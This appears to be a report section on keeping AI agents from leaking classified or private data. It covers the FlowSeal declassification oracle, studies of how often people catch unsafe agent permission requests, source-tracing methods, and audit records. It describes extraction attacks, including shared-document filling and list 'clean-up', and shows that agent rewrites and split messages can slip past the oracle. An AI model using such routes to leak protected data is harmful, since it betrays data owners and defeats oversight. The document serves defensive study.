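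2. When the agent tries to send or share something, the software intercepts the call and looks up the recipient. It lets the message through to recipients whom the data's owner trusts and blocks it for those on a blacklist.
3. For anyone else, it passes the listed records and the proposed message to a separate model, which Shim and colleagues call a declassification oracle.
4. The oracle answers SAFE or BLOCKED. It gives no reason, because a reason could reveal what the records contain.

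SAFE means that nothing in the message derives from a protected record, so a SAFE ruling from the oracle establishes only that the message was labeled higher than its contents warranted. The oracle never approves the release of a secret. To share one, the agent has to ask the owner for consent.

FlowSeal lets a model clear a message for release based on its text, which SafeFlow's rules forbid. FlowSeal can therefore release harmless text that SafeFlow would hold, but it can also release a secret if the model makes a mistake.

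Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each, with an outsider trying to extract private facts from the agent. The outsider might ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, or to "clean up" a list of true and false entries by deleting the false ones. The clean-up reveals private facts even though the agent writes nothing secret, because the entries left on the list are the true ones. When the only defence was careful instructions to the agent, the shared-document attack extracted 52.2 per cent of the private items and the clean-up attack 75.6 per cent. With FlowSeal, the figures were 0.5 and 2.3 per cent. Across all the attacks, leakage with FlowSeal ranged from zero to 3.3 per cent, and the agent completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9 per cent of the best alternative.

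To find out what each part contributed, Shim and colleagues disabled the parts in turn and repeated the shared-document attack.

| Version of FlowSeal | Private items leaked (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5 | 72.4 |
| Oracle always answers BLOCKED | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Oracle always answers SAFE | 24.9 | 79.4 |
| No interception of the agent's calls | 28.4 | 81.2 |

The oracle's judgement makes the system usable, because without it the agent would be either useless or leaky. An oracle that blocks everything should not leak more than one that sometimes answers SAFE, so a difference of about one percentage point in the table means little.

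FlowSeal was too strict when sharing was appropriate. In a version of the test where the owner would agree if asked, only 32.7 per cent of the requested items reached the recipient, compared with 61 to 86 per cent under the other defences. The agent asked for consent less often, so many legitimate requests went unfulfilled.

The oracle's main weakness is that it sometimes fails to recognise a paraphrase. When it blocks a message, the agent often rewrites the message and tries again, and each rewrite gives a paraphrase another chance to get through. Shim and colleagues also warn that an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. They did not test prompt injection, although a classified system would have to expect it. The oracle would also miss the coded list of ships.

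### How well people catch bad requests

Several studies from 2026 measured how people respond when an agent asks for permission. None tested the release of classified text, but they are the closest published evidence on whether a person would do better than a rule or a model.

The largest study comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, while an automated classifier that Anthropic was about to make the default caught 89 per cent.

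In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each and varied how much the screen showed them.

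| Study and type of request | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | One per session | 13.6 |
| Yan, every action needs approval | 7 of 18 | 59.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, full history in time order | 6 of 12 | 67.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, history with its combined effect | 6 of 12 | 75.8 |

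People did much worse in the study where bad requests were rare. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, and some of Yan's bad requests were mild, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the pattern fits what happened within Anthropic's sessions, where testers caught about 17 per cent of early dangerous commands and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Hossain and colleagues also expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

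Asking people to set rules in advance did not help. In another of Yan's groups, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on each action individually. An agency that wants fixed rules for releases should therefore not leave each analyst to set them.

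A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have noticed a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident when they missed those mistakes.

No published study appears to have tested cleared staff. They might do better than these participants because they have training, know the subject and can go to prison for a deliberate leak, whereas Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own at stake. An analyst reviewing releases would also be looking for one kind of mistake instead of every way a command can do damage.

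However, responsibility does not seem to make people check every request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported doing this more often than other developers for six of seven types of action. They may use agents more, and the survey relied on self-reports. Interviews with practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come from fatigue and deadlines, which a clearance does not remove.

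Cleared staff would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent of unsafe releases, especially if they handled only a few a day, but there is no good reason to assume they would catch nearly all.

### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose an office's agents make 200 release requests a day, one request in 500 is unsafe, and reviewers catch half of the unsafe ones. All three figures are assumptions. The expected number of unsafe releases is

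200 × 1/500 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.2 a day,

or about one every five days. If reviewers caught only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, there would be one about every three days. At the 75.8 per cent that Hossain and colleagues measured with their best display, there would be one about every ten days.

That display also had drawbacks. Its users took a median of 33 seconds over each decision, so 200 requests a day would take nearly two hours. They refused 14 per cent of legitimate requests. At that rate, the office would refuse about 28 harmless passages a day, while it would catch an unsafe one only about every three days. Reviewers who learn that almost all their refusals were mistakes have a strong reason to stop refusing.

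A second reviewer would help. The Defense Department policy required two reviews before a document moved between networks. If each reviewer independently caught half of the unsafe passages, they would catch three-quarters together, and the interval would double to ten days. In practice, the second reviewer may relax because the first has already approved the passage.

Automatic screening can also reduce the load. Suppose software could correctly clear 180 of the 200 requests without a person. The remaining 20 would still include the same 0.4 unsafe requests a day, so screening would prevent leaks only if the reviewers caught a larger share of them. They plausibly would, because one request in 50 would now be unsafe and they would have ten times as long to review each one.

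### What the reviewer would need to see

The selection confirmer on a workstation could rely on the source label, the destination label and the text. An agent's source label is the join of the labels on everything it has read, so many of its requests would be marked "Secret to Unclassified" whether or not the passage contained anything secret. The reviewer therefore needs to know which sources shaped the passage.

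Current prompts often leave out even simpler facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes prompts that display a command but not its effect on the user's files, so the user cannot make an informed choice. Hossain and colleagues give an example closer to a release. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but the agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

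Their display shows the user's original restriction verbatim, the exact file and recipient, and a one-sentence statement that the file came from the raw rows. The reviewer can open the record of each step behind that sentence. Showing the history at all produced most of the improvement over a short description. Organising it this way seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per display, the extra benefit could be due to chance. The sentence gave no advantage over the plain history when a violation depended on a chain of several steps.

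For the port summary, a similar display could quote the two sentences, list the Secret report and the news item as possible sources, and show the matching lines in the news item. Software could link the sentences to their sources in several ways, though each can miss some links.

The simplest method is to record every document the agent opens and let each new file inherit the sources of everything that went into it. The software behind Hossain and colleagues' display works this way. It raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. Such a record should include every document that affected the output, but it also includes many irrelevant ones. For the port summary, it would always list the Secret report.

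Matching text narrows the list of likely sources. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares each sentence an agent writes with the most similar passage in each of its inputs. In a small test with about 65 sentences from each of three models, the method identified the right type of source (the user's request, a web page or the model's own knowledge) for 66 to 79 per cent of sentences. Because it checks only what the agent wrote, it would miss a report that led the agent to leave out a ship.

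Another approach is to remove a source and see what changes, which *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) calls leave-one-out attribution. Facts that the model learned during training can defeat this test, just as duplicate documents can. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removing a passage distinguishes claims that came from the supplied documents from claims that came from the model's memory. Six models scored between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory, so the reviewer could not tell which it used by reading more carefully.

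Sources are harder to trace in long tasks, because an agent often writes from its own earlier notes. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, found that methods which examine the whole conversation once tend to stop at those notes and recover only 11 to 38 per cent of the original sources. Applying the same methods repeatedly, to trace each note back to its own sources, recovered 82 to 94 per cent. That would greatly help a reviewer find the relevant paragraph of a Secret report, but the methods could still miss the source that matters.

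None of these methods is reliable enough to clear a passage alone. Generating the passage again without the Secret report, as Siddiqui and colleagues do, is safer. If the new version is good enough, the agent can send it, and nobody has to judge whether the first contained a secret. Reviewers could then focus on passages that cannot be written without the report. For those, a traced list of sources would at least lead them to the right paragraphs and their classification marks.

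### A record and a responsible person

Review leaves a record of who released each passage, even if the reviewer misses many unsafe ones. An agent system could keep a fuller record than IBM's selection manager did by storing the released passage, the documents the agent had read and exactly what the reviewer saw. If a fact from the Secret report later appeared in public, investigators could find every released passage that might have drawn on the report and stop similar releases.

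Few agent users keep such records now. Wu and colleagues found that only 20 per cent of the developers they surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten software frameworks for running agents and found none that produces an approval record an outside party can verify.

Software could keep a log without human confirmation, but no person would then be accountable for the decision. An agency can question, retrain or prosecute a reviewer, or withdraw their authority, which gives the reviewer a reason to refuse when in doubt. A reviewer may also know something that isn't in any of the documents, such as that an operation starts tonight.

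It is fair to hold reviewers responsible only for what they could have noticed. A reviewer who approves a list of cargo ships that hides a coded message has not been careless, because no amount of attention would have exposed the code. A reviewer who has to approve 200 passages a day also has a partial excuse, and whoever set that workload is then largely to blame for a leak.
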